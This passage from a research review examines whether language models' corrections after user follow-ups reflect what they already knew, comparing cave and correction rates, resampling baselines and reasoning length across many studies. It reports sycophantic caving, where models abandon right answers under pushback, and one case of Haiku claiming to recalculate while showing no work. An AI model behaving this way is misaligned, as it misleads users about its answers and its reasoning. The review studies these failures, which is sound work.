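The wording of the prompts matters a great deal. The mildest prompt included a warning that the task may contain an impossible premise and a request to judge feasibility first. The next one stated that the question was a trap with one impossible premise and included a request for an explanation, but it didn't identify the premise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this change in wording raised the rate from 60.1% to 95.5%. The model had apparently failed partly because it lacked confidence that something was wrong, which the second prompt supplied.

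If the model succeeds when given only the bare claim, that is good evidence that it knows the relevant fact. But that prompt also singles out the fact from everything else the model knows, which a user making an ordinary request won't do.

Every item contains an impossibility, so a model that called every request impossible would get a perfect score under all three prompts. Wu and colleagues' tests of remedies have the same limitation. Telling the models to check feasibility first raised the share of traps avoided from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Wagner's results are a reason to ask how many sensible requests these models would now turn down, but the study can't measure this because it included none.

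The retest also left out most of the worst failures. DeepSeek R1 carried out the task without any objection on 59.7% of items, and nobody tried the three prompts on those. Wu and colleagues take a more modest position in an appendix than in their main text, acknowledging that their before-and-after comparisons don't by themselves establish a causal claim about what a model knows internally.

### A right answer that still depends on distance

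Another way to check a model's reasons is to vary a detail that should make no difference. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. At each step they computed a score, log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive), from the probabilities a model gave the two words before writing any reasoning. A positive score favors walking. The score should fall as the distance to the coffee shop grows, but for the car wash it should favor driving at every distance and need not change.

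They tested seven models whose weights are public. In every one, the car wash score fell as distance increased, much as the coffee shop score did, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97. Six of the models preferred walking in all six wordings of the original 100-meter question. The requirement did have some influence. At 10 meters, Qwen3-4B scored 26.7 for coffee and 12.8 for the car wash, which is a large shift toward driving, but it still strongly favored walking.

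The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six wordings, so it would pass the usual test. But its score also varied with distance, with a correlation of 0.92. At 10 meters it scored 0.9 for coffee, a weak preference for walking, and −2.1 for the car wash, a preference for driving. The change of errand reversed the preference, but distance still affected the choice as it did for coffee.

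In the paired questions, GPT-OSS-120B chose the cautious option only 48% of the time on the 16 scenarios where something has to be present at the destination, so whatever led it to answer "drive" at the car wash didn't carry over to similar errands. This weakens the objection that the model was right at every distance and that a longer trip is one more reason to drive.

A follow-up could have the same limited effect. If it lowers the score by a fixed amount, a model near the threshold will change its answer and appear to have understood, while a model further away will repeat "walk". The difference between them would then reflect their starting scores as well as how they interpreted the user's question.

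### The same nudge where no requirement applies

Selectivity can be measured after a follow-up too. Suppose a model answers "walk" to someone who wants a car washed and also to someone who wants a gift card from the car wash. The first answer is wrong and the second is right. The user then sends the same message in both conversations, such as "Check that your plan is feasible." The model's weights, its first answer and the follow-up are now identical, and only the deciding fact differs. With *f* for the follow-up, selectivity is

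*S*f = P(drive | car, "walk", *f*) − P(drive | gift card, "walk", *f*)

Jo's experiment measured only the first of these probabilities. With a leading follow-up and an empty system prompt, it was 95%. If the second were 5%, selectivity would be 0.90, and the correction would depend on the need to bring the car. If the second were also 95%, selectivity would be 0, and the follow-up would make the model say "drive" whether or not the car was needed.

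No study has done this for the car wash or similar questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested feedback on planted errors and on answers that real users had criticized, but they didn't send the same feedback to answers known to be right. Wagner gave the instruction before the model had answered.

A version of the irrelevant clause would also be useful. After "walk", the user could ask, "How will I carry my umbrella if I am walking?" This has the same form as Jo's question and raises the same doubt about walking, but doesn't mention getting the car washed. If the model switched to "drive" as often as it did for Jo, it would be hard to attribute the correction to the content of Jo's question.

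Li and colleagues used only single prompts, so applying their results to follow-ups is an inference. In a conversation, the model's earlier answer, "walk", is already in the context and may make the model more likely to repeat it, which would reduce needless changes, but the user's apparent doubt may have the opposite effect. The single-prompt data can't show which effect is stronger.

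## Would the same follow-up overturn a right answer?

Jo followed up only on wrong answers, so we don't know how often the same question would have overturned a right one (the cave rate). If a challenge overturns right and wrong answers alike, a correction shows that the model tends to switch when challenged, and is little evidence of what it knew.

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer classification questions, such as whether an argument is valid, and then challenged every answer. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average. All ten became less accurate, with an average drop of 17%.

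Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so the changes weren't random. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. It still lost accuracy, partly because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones and partly because a changed wrong answer can still be wrong. Accuracy fell by about 8 points when the challenge was "Are you sure?" and by about 23 when it was "I don't think so, are you sure?" Laban and colleagues capped each reply at 200 tokens, and the median reply to a challenge was 36 words long, so the models wrote out very little reasoning before they decided.

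### When a challenge raises accuracy

Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *c* the correction rate and *k* the cave rate. A challenge corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers, which make up 1 − *a* of the total, and spoils a share *k* of the right ones. Accuracy therefore changes by

Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The gain and the loss cancel when *c* = *a*(*c* + *k*). The break-even accuracy is therefore

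*a*₀ = *c*/(*c* + *k*)

A challenge raises accuracy if *a* is below *a*₀ and lowers it if *a* is above.

The more accurate a model is, the more right answers a follow-up can overturn and the fewer errors it can correct. A model with 95% accuracy on 100 questions has 5 errors and 95 right answers. If its cave rate is above 1/19, or about 5%, its accuracy falls even if it corrects every error, as *Correction and Corruption* (2026) points out. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect for reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly.

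Accuracy can therefore fall even when a model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The break-even accuracy is a better sign of blind switching. Suppose a model changes the same share *s* of its right and wrong answers and picks at random among the other *n* − 1 options. Its cave rate is *s* and its correction rate is *s*/(*n* − 1), so its break-even accuracy is 1/*n*, the score it would get by guessing. That is 25% with four options and 50% for "walk or drive". A model with a break-even accuracy well above the guessing level must change wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, choose replacements better than chance, or both.

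### Short replies and full replies

In *Room to Reconsider* (November 2026), Lee measured both rates in four small open models, three from the Qwen3 family and OLMo-2 7B. The four-option questions came from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Each model had to name an option immediately, without reasoning. The user then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", whether the answer was right or wrong. The model replied freely up to a token limit, and Lee read its final choice from the probabilities the model assigned to the four letters.

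Reading the letters this way avoids the mistakes software can make when it searches a reply for an answer. It also avoids a problem raised in *The Calibration Floor* (2026), that a second reply may seem to correct an error when it has only fixed the first reply's format.

The table gives Lee's results in percent, with the change in accuracy in points. The break-even column is calculated from Lee's rates.

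| Model and test | Token limit | First answers right | Cave rate | Correction rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU | 96 | 54.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 45.8 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 59.4 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0 | 13.6 | 43.2 | 76.1 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2 | 13.0 | 21.8 | 62.6 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5 | 12.6 | 43.1 | 77.4 | +3.8 |
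| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0 | 16.9 | 27.3 | 61.8 | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0 | 19.7 | 33.7 | 63.1 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9 | 3.6 | 21.3 | 85.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9 | 3.6 | 49.6 | 93.2 | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6 | 12.8 | 36.8 | 74.2 | −1.2 |

With the higher token limit, Qwen3-4B first got 66 of every 100 MMLU questions right and 34 wrong. When challenged, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers, a gain of 14.7 points, and changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, a loss of 9.0 points. The net gain was 5.7 points. The break-even accuracy, the initial accuracy at which gains and losses would cancel, was 0.432/(0.432 + 0.136), or 76%. With at most 96 tokens, the model corrected only 12.3% of its errors and lost slightly more right answers than it gained.

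Raising the limit mainly increased the correction rate. On ARC, Qwen3-4B's cave rate was 3.6% at both limits, while its correction rate rose from 21.3% to 49.6%. Lee concludes that short limits mainly hide self-correction. That may also apply to the 2023 results, although those models were much older and the tasks were different.

Every break-even accuracy in the table is well above 25%, so none of these models was switching blindly, even with short replies. Qwen3-4B's 43.2% also exceeds the 33% that elimination alone would give a model that always switched. But with the higher limit, it still abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had first given a probability of at least 90%.

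Lee also tested whether caving and correcting come from a single tendency to change the answer. Lee trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, and then applied it to right answers. Adding the probe's output to the model's confidence improved predictions of caving in all three models tested when replies were short, but not when they were full. The probe used activity from just before the reply, so the difference must come from what the model went on to write. In another test, Lee gave Qwen3-4B no room to reason and altered its internal activity to stop it from caving. The cave rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but the correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

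A correction in a short reply may therefore reflect little more than a tendency to switch answers, which is stronger when the model is unsure. A correction in a full reply is better evidence that the model worked something out. But in Lee's experiment, the challenge also gave the model its first chance to reason in writing. Lee didn't test the model with that chance but without a challenge, so the 43% can't be attributed to the user's doubt.

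### Deleting the follow-up

A matched control repeats an exchange without the follow-up line, to isolate that line's effect. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, October 2026) used this method to study eleven frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, replaying stored conversations about 760,000 times. Each conversation contained a question, an answer, a line of pushback and a request to state a final answer. The control omitted only the pushback. The effect of a line is the rate at which answers change with it, minus the rate without it.

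The subtraction matters because a request for a final answer can change answers by itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers to the longer arithmetic problems without any pushback. When Huang and Zhang replaced a model's first answer with a bare wrong one, Haiku corrected it 41% of the time in the control condition, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 11% of the time. Without a control, a researcher would attribute all of these corrections to the user's challenge.

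The study compared follow-ups that assert the opposite answer with follow-ups that only dispute the model's answer. On 240 short moral stories, where no answer counts as correct, the models' ranking under one type was almost unrelated to their ranking under the other, so a model's response to one type is a poor guide to its response to the other. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often than in the control when the user was "fairly confident" of the opposite view, but only 5 points more often after "I don't think your answer is right." For Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points.

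The effect of pushback was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's repeated answers were split than on stories where they all agreed. Even unanimous answers could change, however. In all 21 tries, Claude Sonnet 5 judged it acceptable to pour water on an open wound to clean it, but it reversed that verdict when the user claimed to be fairly confident the act was wrong. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, changed its own first verdict in 2 of 24,000 replays.

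### Recalculating or giving way

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems with known answers to distinguish correcting an error from giving in to the follow-up. In one, *x* starts at 60 and *y* at 10. Each round adds *y* to *x* if *x* is even and subtracts it if *x* is odd, takes the result modulo 139, and then raises *y* by one, returning it to 6 when it passes 22. The model has to say whether *x* is larger or smaller than 93.5 after 54 rounds. Because there are only two options, switching from a wrong answer always gives the right one, so the test is whether the model switches from wrong answers more readily than from right ones.

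Huang and Zhang ran this test on six of the eleven models. Of the other five, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were too accurate for it. For each model tested, they subtracted the effect of pushback on right answers from its effect on wrong ones. They gave equal weight to problems the model usually gets right and problems it usually gets wrong, because otherwise a model that merely returns to its usual answer could appear to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

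When challenged, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers much more often than right ones. The gap was 51 percentage points when the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer and 65 points when the user wrote only "I don't think your answer is right". Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones when the user asserted the opposite answer. That pattern didn't hold when the user suggested no other answer. The gap was close to zero when the user simply disagreed, and "Are you sure?" made Haiku abandon wrong answers 17.5 points more often than right ones.

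The replies help explain the contrast. Huang and Zhang counted a reply as recomputing if it wrote out at least three intermediate values. Without pushback, 15% of Sonnet's replies did so. Four of the six civil lines of pushback raised that share to between 70% and 91%, and about 85 to 94% of the recomputing replies ended with the right answer. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, recomputing replies accounted for 29.7 points of the effect on Sonnet, and other replies accounted for 2.2. For Haiku, recomputing replies accounted for 12.3 points and other replies for 51.3, so most of its changes came without visible recomputing.

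Visible recomputation is good evidence because the user's follow-up contains no intermediate values, so a model that writes out correct rounds must have calculated them itself. Huang and Zhang used a program to rerun the written rounds and found that every round was correct in over 98% of the replies where a model restarted from scratch. A reply that calls a plan impractical and then changes its answer gives readers much less to check.

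Recomputation has limits as evidence. Huang and Zhang found that most of the wrong values arose when a model wrote correct rounds, stopped early and asserted a wrong final value. A model can also merely claim to recalculate. In the 54-round example, *x* is 87, so "smaller" is right. Haiku first answered "smaller", though it had calculated *x* as 93. After the user backed "larger", Haiku said it was recalculating carefully, showed no calculation, and changed its value to 94 and its answer to "larger".

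A lack of visible work also doesn't prove that a model merely deferred to the user. When the user claimed to be certain of the opposite answer, only 43% of Sonnet's replies showed their work, yet Sonnet still abandoned its wrong answers 46 percentage points more often than its right ones. The count of intermediate values measures what a model wrote, which may differ from how it reached its answer.

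Even an honest recalculation only partly supports the "all along" view. It shows that Sonnet already had the method, since nobody taught it the steps, but not that it had the answer. In one reported case, Sonnet first answered wrongly because it stopped partway through a derivation and guessed, and the challenge led it to do the work it had skipped.

An error can also be harder to correct when the conversation already contains an argument for it. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet's first answers with complete derivations, some correct and some with a mistake in one round. After "I don't think your answer is right", Sonnet corrected 57% of the flawed derivations and abandoned 6% of the correct ones. After "Are you sure?", it corrected 38% and abandoned 4%. Sonnet distinguished well between flawed and correct derivations, but once the controls are subtracted, it gave up flawed derivations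 less often than bare wrong answers, by 29 points after the first prompt and 41 after the second. This gives some support to Jo's suggestion that a model is harder to correct after it has made an orderly four-step argument for walking.

### Short factual answers

Tran got far worse results with short factual answers, also in October 2026. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. When the user wrote only that the answer seemed wrong, the model corrected 12 of its 81 errors (a 15% correction rate) and abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers (a 60% cave rate). Accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%.

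Asking again without a challenge overturned fewer right answers. When told not to change its answer unless it was sure of an error, the model corrected none of its 81 errors and changed only five right answers to wrong ones. After a plain "Again, briefly", it corrected 4 wrong answers and overturned 12 right ones. Across all the models and question sets Tran tested, models given the more cautious request typically corrected only about 2 answers per 200 questions.

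The 12 corrections are still some evidence of capability, because random switching can't explain them on open-ended questions. The right answer was probably among the model's candidate answers. But the same challenge led the model to give up 60% of its right answers, so it apparently couldn't reliably distinguish right candidates from wrong ones. A high rate of giving up right answers therefore weakens the claim that the model knew the answer, even when luck can't explain the correction.

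Irrelevant material can evidently overturn right answers too, much as doubt does. Tran showed four models a sentence from a reference document after they had answered, without objecting to their answers. When the sentence contained the right answer, the models corrected 67 to 76% of the errors that had remained after the question was repeated once. When it didn't, they corrected at most 12% of those errors and changed 22 to 70% of their right answers to wrong ones, depending on the model.

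### Why the results differ

One likely explanation is how much room the model had to reason. Tran asked for brief answers and tried no prompt that called for reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B's correction rate of 15% is close to the 12% that Lee found for Qwen3-4B with 96 tokens, and far below the 43% that Qwen3-4B reached with 1,024. Grade-school math is a useful check because models can work out the answers instead of having to remember them. When Tran required short answers to these problems too, asking again corrected only 14 of 188 errors. Being able to recalculate an answer seems to help little if the model doesn't write out the calculation.

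Giving a model more room may not be enough either. In *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a model playing computer games often misread evidence it already had. Five sentences of advice to check its work did not make the right next step more likely, but a note stating the missed fact did. This fits Tran's finding that a follow-up works best when it supplies the answer.

The type of task also makes a difference. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reconsider their answers without hints. One task, called SAT, was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values can be hard to find but are easy to check. The table compares Haiku 4.5's results on SAT with those on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from Humanity's Last Exam. The rates are calculated from the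 shares of answers that Stav and colleagues report.

| Task | Right at first | Correction rate | Cave rate | Right after reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| BBEH | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |

On SAT, Haiku fixed most of its errors and lost no right answers. On the expert exam, it lost more than three quarters of its right answers, many of which may have been lucky guesses. Its accuracy still rose, because it had few right answers to lose. A model can therefore improve its score on hard questions even if it hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The comparison isn't exact, because on BBEH and the expert exam Haiku also had to write a critique before revising.

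Models respond differently to follow-ups even on the same task, as Sonnet and Haiku did on arithmetic. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) challenged four leading models' answers to 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Some models abandoned right answers under pressure, while others strongly resisted it, and their accuracy on the first answers did not explain the difference.

The wording of the challenge can change both rates. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (September 2026) reexamined SycEval, a benchmark that had reported more caving when an objection comes before the model's answer than when it comes after. At SycEval's two mildest levels, only the earlier objection named an alternative answer. When Gupta and colleagues named one in both cases, models caved more to the later objection in three of five tests. The table shows the effect of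 naming an answer in the later objection, on multiple-choice questions. The user named a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and the right answer if the first was wrong.

| Model | Cave rate, no answer named | Cave rate, wrong answer named | Correction rate, no answer named | Correction rate, right answer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5% | 43.5% | 12.1% | 77.8% |
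| Qwen3-4B | 2.0% | 1.0% | 13.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 59.2% | 44.2% | 96.0% |

Qwen3-4B accepted many right suggestions and almost no wrong ones, so its corrections were more than agreement with the user. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 96% of its errors when told the answer, but it also gave up most of its right answers when the user named a wrong one. Its correction rate alone would therefore make its judgment look much better than it is.

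The placement of a formatting instruction can affect how often a model caves. SycEval's follow-up includes an instruction to reply concisely. When Gupta and colleagues moved that instruction into the original question in an open-ended test, Llama-3.1-8B's replies to the challenge grew from about 175 to 509 characters, and its cave rate fell from 54.7% to 42.8%, while its correction rate barely changed. In Lee's experiment, longer replies mainly raised the correction rate, so allowing longer replies doesn't affect every model the same way.

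A model can also have a low cave rate because it rarely changes its answers, right or wrong. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained models to keep right answers when a user pushed a wrong one. On a fact-checking test, the training cut Llama-3.1-8B's cave rate by 33 points, but the model became about 50 points less likely to correct an error after reading evidence for the right answer. Training it to keep right answers and to correct errors at the same time worked better, but did not always remove the conflict between the two.

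A high correction rate and a low cave rate on the car wash question could still have another explanation, because a follow-up may push a model toward a particular option regardless of the facts. When Laban and colleagues challenged Claude 1.3 on whether arguments were valid, 94% of its changes went from "invalid" to "valid". If Jo's question merely pushes the model toward driving, the model will change every "walk" to "drive" and keep every "drive", so a researcher would still need the comparison with the gift card errand.

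## Would another try or more room to think have done as well?

A follow-up gives a model a second try, and the model often writes more before its second answer than before its first. The extra try or the extra reasoning could correct an error regardless of what the user wrote. Only if fresh tries and extra reasoning would have corrected fewer errors is a high correction rate evidence that the content of the message mattered.

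### What a fresh draw would correct

Suppose a researcher asks the same question in two separate conversations, and the model has a chance *p* of answering correctly each time. It fails first and then succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Over a set of questions with different values of *p*, the expected correction rate from resampling is

*c*₀ = mean of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ mean of (1 − *p*)

If the model's chance of answering correctly, *p*, is 0.9 for half the questions and 0.1 for the other half, it gets 50% right overall. The mean of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 and the mean of 1 − *p* is 0.5, so a fresh draw corrects only 18% of the errors. This is because nine out of ten errors are on the hard questions, where another try rarely helps. The baseline can be very different on other sets of questions, even if the model's accuracy is the same.

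| Chance of success | First answers right | Errors corrected by a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every question | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 on half, 0.1 on half | 50% | 18% |
| 1 on half, 0 on half | 50% | 0% |

An equivalent formula is *c*₀ = *m* − Var(*p*)/(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average of *p* and Var(*p*) is its variance across questions. So on average, the share of errors that resampling corrects can't exceed the share of questions the model gets right initially. Resampling also replaces as many right answers with wrong ones as the reverse, so accuracy doesn't change. A follow-up that raises accuracy when sent after every answer must therefore do more than resample the answer.

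A user who knows the answer can correct more errors by asking again until the model gets it right. With the values of 0.9 and 0.1, up to eight fresh tries would correct 61% of the errors.

### The baseline for the car wash

With an empty system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 of Jo's first tries. If *p* had been 14%, it would have failed 20 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so we can be 95% confident that *p* was below about 14%. After the follow-up, the model corrected 19 of its 20 answers. Even with *p* at 14%, 20 fresh tries would produce at least 19 successes in only about one in a quadrillion experiments.

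Resampling is also a poor explanation for the runs with a role and user facts. The model was right at first in 6 of 20 runs and corrected all 14 errors. Even if *p* were 50%, 14 successes in a row would happen about once in 16,000 experiments.

In the runs with a role and the STAR framework, by contrast, the model was right at first in 17 of 20, so a new attempt would correct an error about 85% of the time. The follow-up corrected two of the three errors, which gives no reason to think it helped more than a new attempt would have. The same would apply to a model that often succeeds without help, such as GLM-4.7 in Wunderlich's test.

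### Starting over or looking back

In a conversation, the model can see its earlier answer, which it can't do in a fresh draw. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) measured how much difference this makes on 378 short programming tasks, using three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. When a program failed its tests, the model got up to eight more tries, with one of four prompts. The table gives the share of failed tasks that the model eventually solved, calculated from Verma's success rates. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights.

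| Prompt for each retry | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task only | 42% | 45% | 38% |
| Task, failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 28% | 28% | 32% |
| Task, failed program and test results | 28% | 34% | 35% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 28% | 36% | 41% |

The two smaller models did best when they started over. For the largest, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The test results seemed to raise the smallest model's overall success rate by 12.2 points compared with no retry, but lowered it by 6.1 points compared with starting over.

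Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33 to 68% of retries, compared with 2 to 14% when they started over. Across six setups from two model families, the loss was greatest for the models with the worst first attempts, so it may be negligible for today's leading models.

Anchoring makes the redraw baseline harder to interpret. If a model's own wrong answer makes it more likely to repeat that answer, a follow-up that only matches the baseline may still have helped by counteracting this effect. İşcan's finding that facts about a failed program beat a placebo doesn't necessarily conflict with Verma's result, because eight attempts had already failed in İşcan's cases, so fresh tries were unlikely to succeed.

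### More writing, or better writing

A lack of space didn't cause the car wash errors. Jo allowed up to 512 tokens for every reply, including the first. Adding a role made the first replies longer and raised the median response time from 4.6 to 7.6 seconds, but the model still failed all 20 times. Adding STAR as well raised the time only slightly, to 7.9 seconds, and the model succeeded 17 times, so the improvement came from what the model wrote rather than how much.

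STAR, a general framework that doesn't mention any problem with walking, did about as well as the leading follow-up, since the gap between 17 and 19 out of 20 could easily be chance. This is the best evidence in Jo's data that the model didn't need the user to point out the problem, though it still needed an instruction to set out its task.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Researchers can turn reasoning on or off in some models, which changes how much a model writes without changing its weights. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), a Google Research study, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They asked 1,000 questions from each of two factual recall tests, SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions. Most questions required a single fact, such as who wrote a particular book, so there was little to work out.

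The researchers drew 100 answers for each question and setting and computed pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in *k* tries. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both tests, and the gap often widened as *k* grew. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k. If reasoning had only made the model's likelier answers come up more often, the gap should have closed over many draws. Earlier studies of mathematics and code usually did find that the gap closed when they compared models before and after training to reason.

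A high pass@k can include lucky guesses. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 tries because more tries make it more likely that flawed reasoning will reach the right answer by chance. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing EntityQuestions topics with many possible answers, though questions that ask for a year are easier to guess.

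The gains didn't come mainly from breaking questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions involved one step, and the multi-step questions showed no clear sign of benefiting more, though there were too few of them to rule out a moderate difference.

Reasoning might also help by making answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and eight answers to each question. More variety should raise the share of questions a model gets right at least once, but not the share it gets right nearly every time. In six models trained to reason, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning raised both shares. When Calderon and colleagues prompted three Gemma 3 models without that training to think step by step, the models got more questions right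 at least once but were right less consistently, so the extra reasoning worked much like extra tries.

### Why reasoning helps a model remember

Gekhman and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for the cause. They replaced its reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was just as long, and had the model answer. The table shows how often it was right on a single try.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
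|---|---|---|
| None (reasoning off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out 2.5 to 4% of the questions, so the comparison is approximate. But on a single try, most of the gain seems to have come from meaningless text, though real reasoning did better over many tries. Meaningless tokens probably help because a model does some computation for every token in its context, so they give it more computation before it answers.

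The model might work better in the mode it was trained to use. To check, Gekhman and colleagues left reasoning on but inserted "Let me think." only once. This helped less than repeating the sentence, so length mattered too. On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler improved performance up to about 2,000 tokens, but performance declined from about 4,000.

The content of the reasoning also helped. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, but with reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any that gave the answer, and showed the rest to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning and worked far better than filler of the same length, so a model can apparently help itself answer a question by first recalling related facts.

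Those hints can be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked facts in the reasoning on EntityQuestions. When every fact they could check was true, 71.1% of answers were right, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of the gap arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

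These results make it harder to interpret a correction that comes after an empty follow-up such as "Are you sure?" The question contains no facts, but it can lead a model to write more, and both the extra length and the facts the model writes down can help. Even a model that reasons by default may have room to improve. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an explicit request to think step by step, and concluded that such models don't, by default, reason as well as they can when recalling facts.

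### Does extra computation reveal an ability or create one?

The case for "reveal" is strong when the model writes all the extra text itself. Gemini wasn't given the names of the kings; its weights supplied both the list and the step from the list to the tenth king. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. If a person remembers a name after thinking of related things, we would say they knew it all along. The case is stronger still when the added text is "Let me think.", because those words contain no information about the question. Millière and Rathkopf would presumably count this as another case of too little computation hiding an ability.

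The case for "create" draws on mathematics. Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. A transformer that writes out steps can store intermediate results in its text and read them back, and with enough steps it can simulate any computer program.

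*Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether two points in a network are connected. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size can't do this for networks of every size without writing out steps, whatever its weights. Its computation is too shallow, and resampling wouldn't reliably fix that. It would be odd to say that the model had the ability without written steps but failed to show it.

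This argument applies only weakly to short questions, because the results concern inputs that can grow without limit. They don't imply that a model needs written steps to see that a car has to be at the car wash. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also notes that its proofs of what transformers can do with written steps don't show that training will teach them to do it.

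Philosophers have a different argument for the "create" position. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook a person reliably consults can be part of that person's mind. Van Duijn and colleagues apply the idea to language models that store notes outside their weights, and point out that studies of cognition differ in what they examine, such as the model alone or the model with its tools. *The Library Theorem* (2026) goes further and describes a transformer with an indexed file system as "not a transformer with a tool but a different cognitive system". By the same reasoning, if a model needs to write before it can answer, the ability belongs only to the model and its text together.

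*The Library Theorem* applies only if the system actually consults the external store. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes a comparison that could test this for written reasoning. A researcher would compare a model's direct answer with its answers after its own reasoning, after correct reasoning that the researcher supplies, after a slightly corrupted version, and after irrelevant text of the same length. If the corrupted version changes the answer, the model is using the text.

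The two sides can agree on every measurement and still disagree about what counts as "the model". It seems fair to include the text a chatbot writes, since it writes text in ordinary use. Including the user's messages is much harder to justify. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses whether people whose minds extend into AI systems could inherit those systems' grasp of concepts. Reversed, that reasoning would credit Jo's corrected answers to the user and the model together, which is close to what skeptics about corrections say. STAR is a borderline case, because the model wrote the steps but the instruction to write them came from outside.

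### Combining facts without writing

Researchers can measure what a model can do with and without written steps even if they haven't chosen between these views. A common test uses two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In the direct version of the test, the model must answer immediately.

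A right answer doesn't prove that the model combined the facts. "Imagine" and Yoko Ono often appear together, so a model may have learned a direct link. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) cites work in which removing such shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out shortcuts by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts such as Russ being married to Hay and Hay being born in a city called Showing. The models also trained on hundreds of worked two-hop questions about other characters. Afterwards, the models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They usually answered new two-hop questions correctly if they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance if they couldn't.

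One possible explanation is that information passes through a transformer's layers in order. If the fact about Hay's birthplace is in an earlier layer than the fact about Russ's marriage, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the city. Writing "Hay" starts a new pass through all the layers, so the model can then look it up. But the facts should be in the right order about half the time, which would put accuracy near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained one model to store the facts in the right order, and it still failed.

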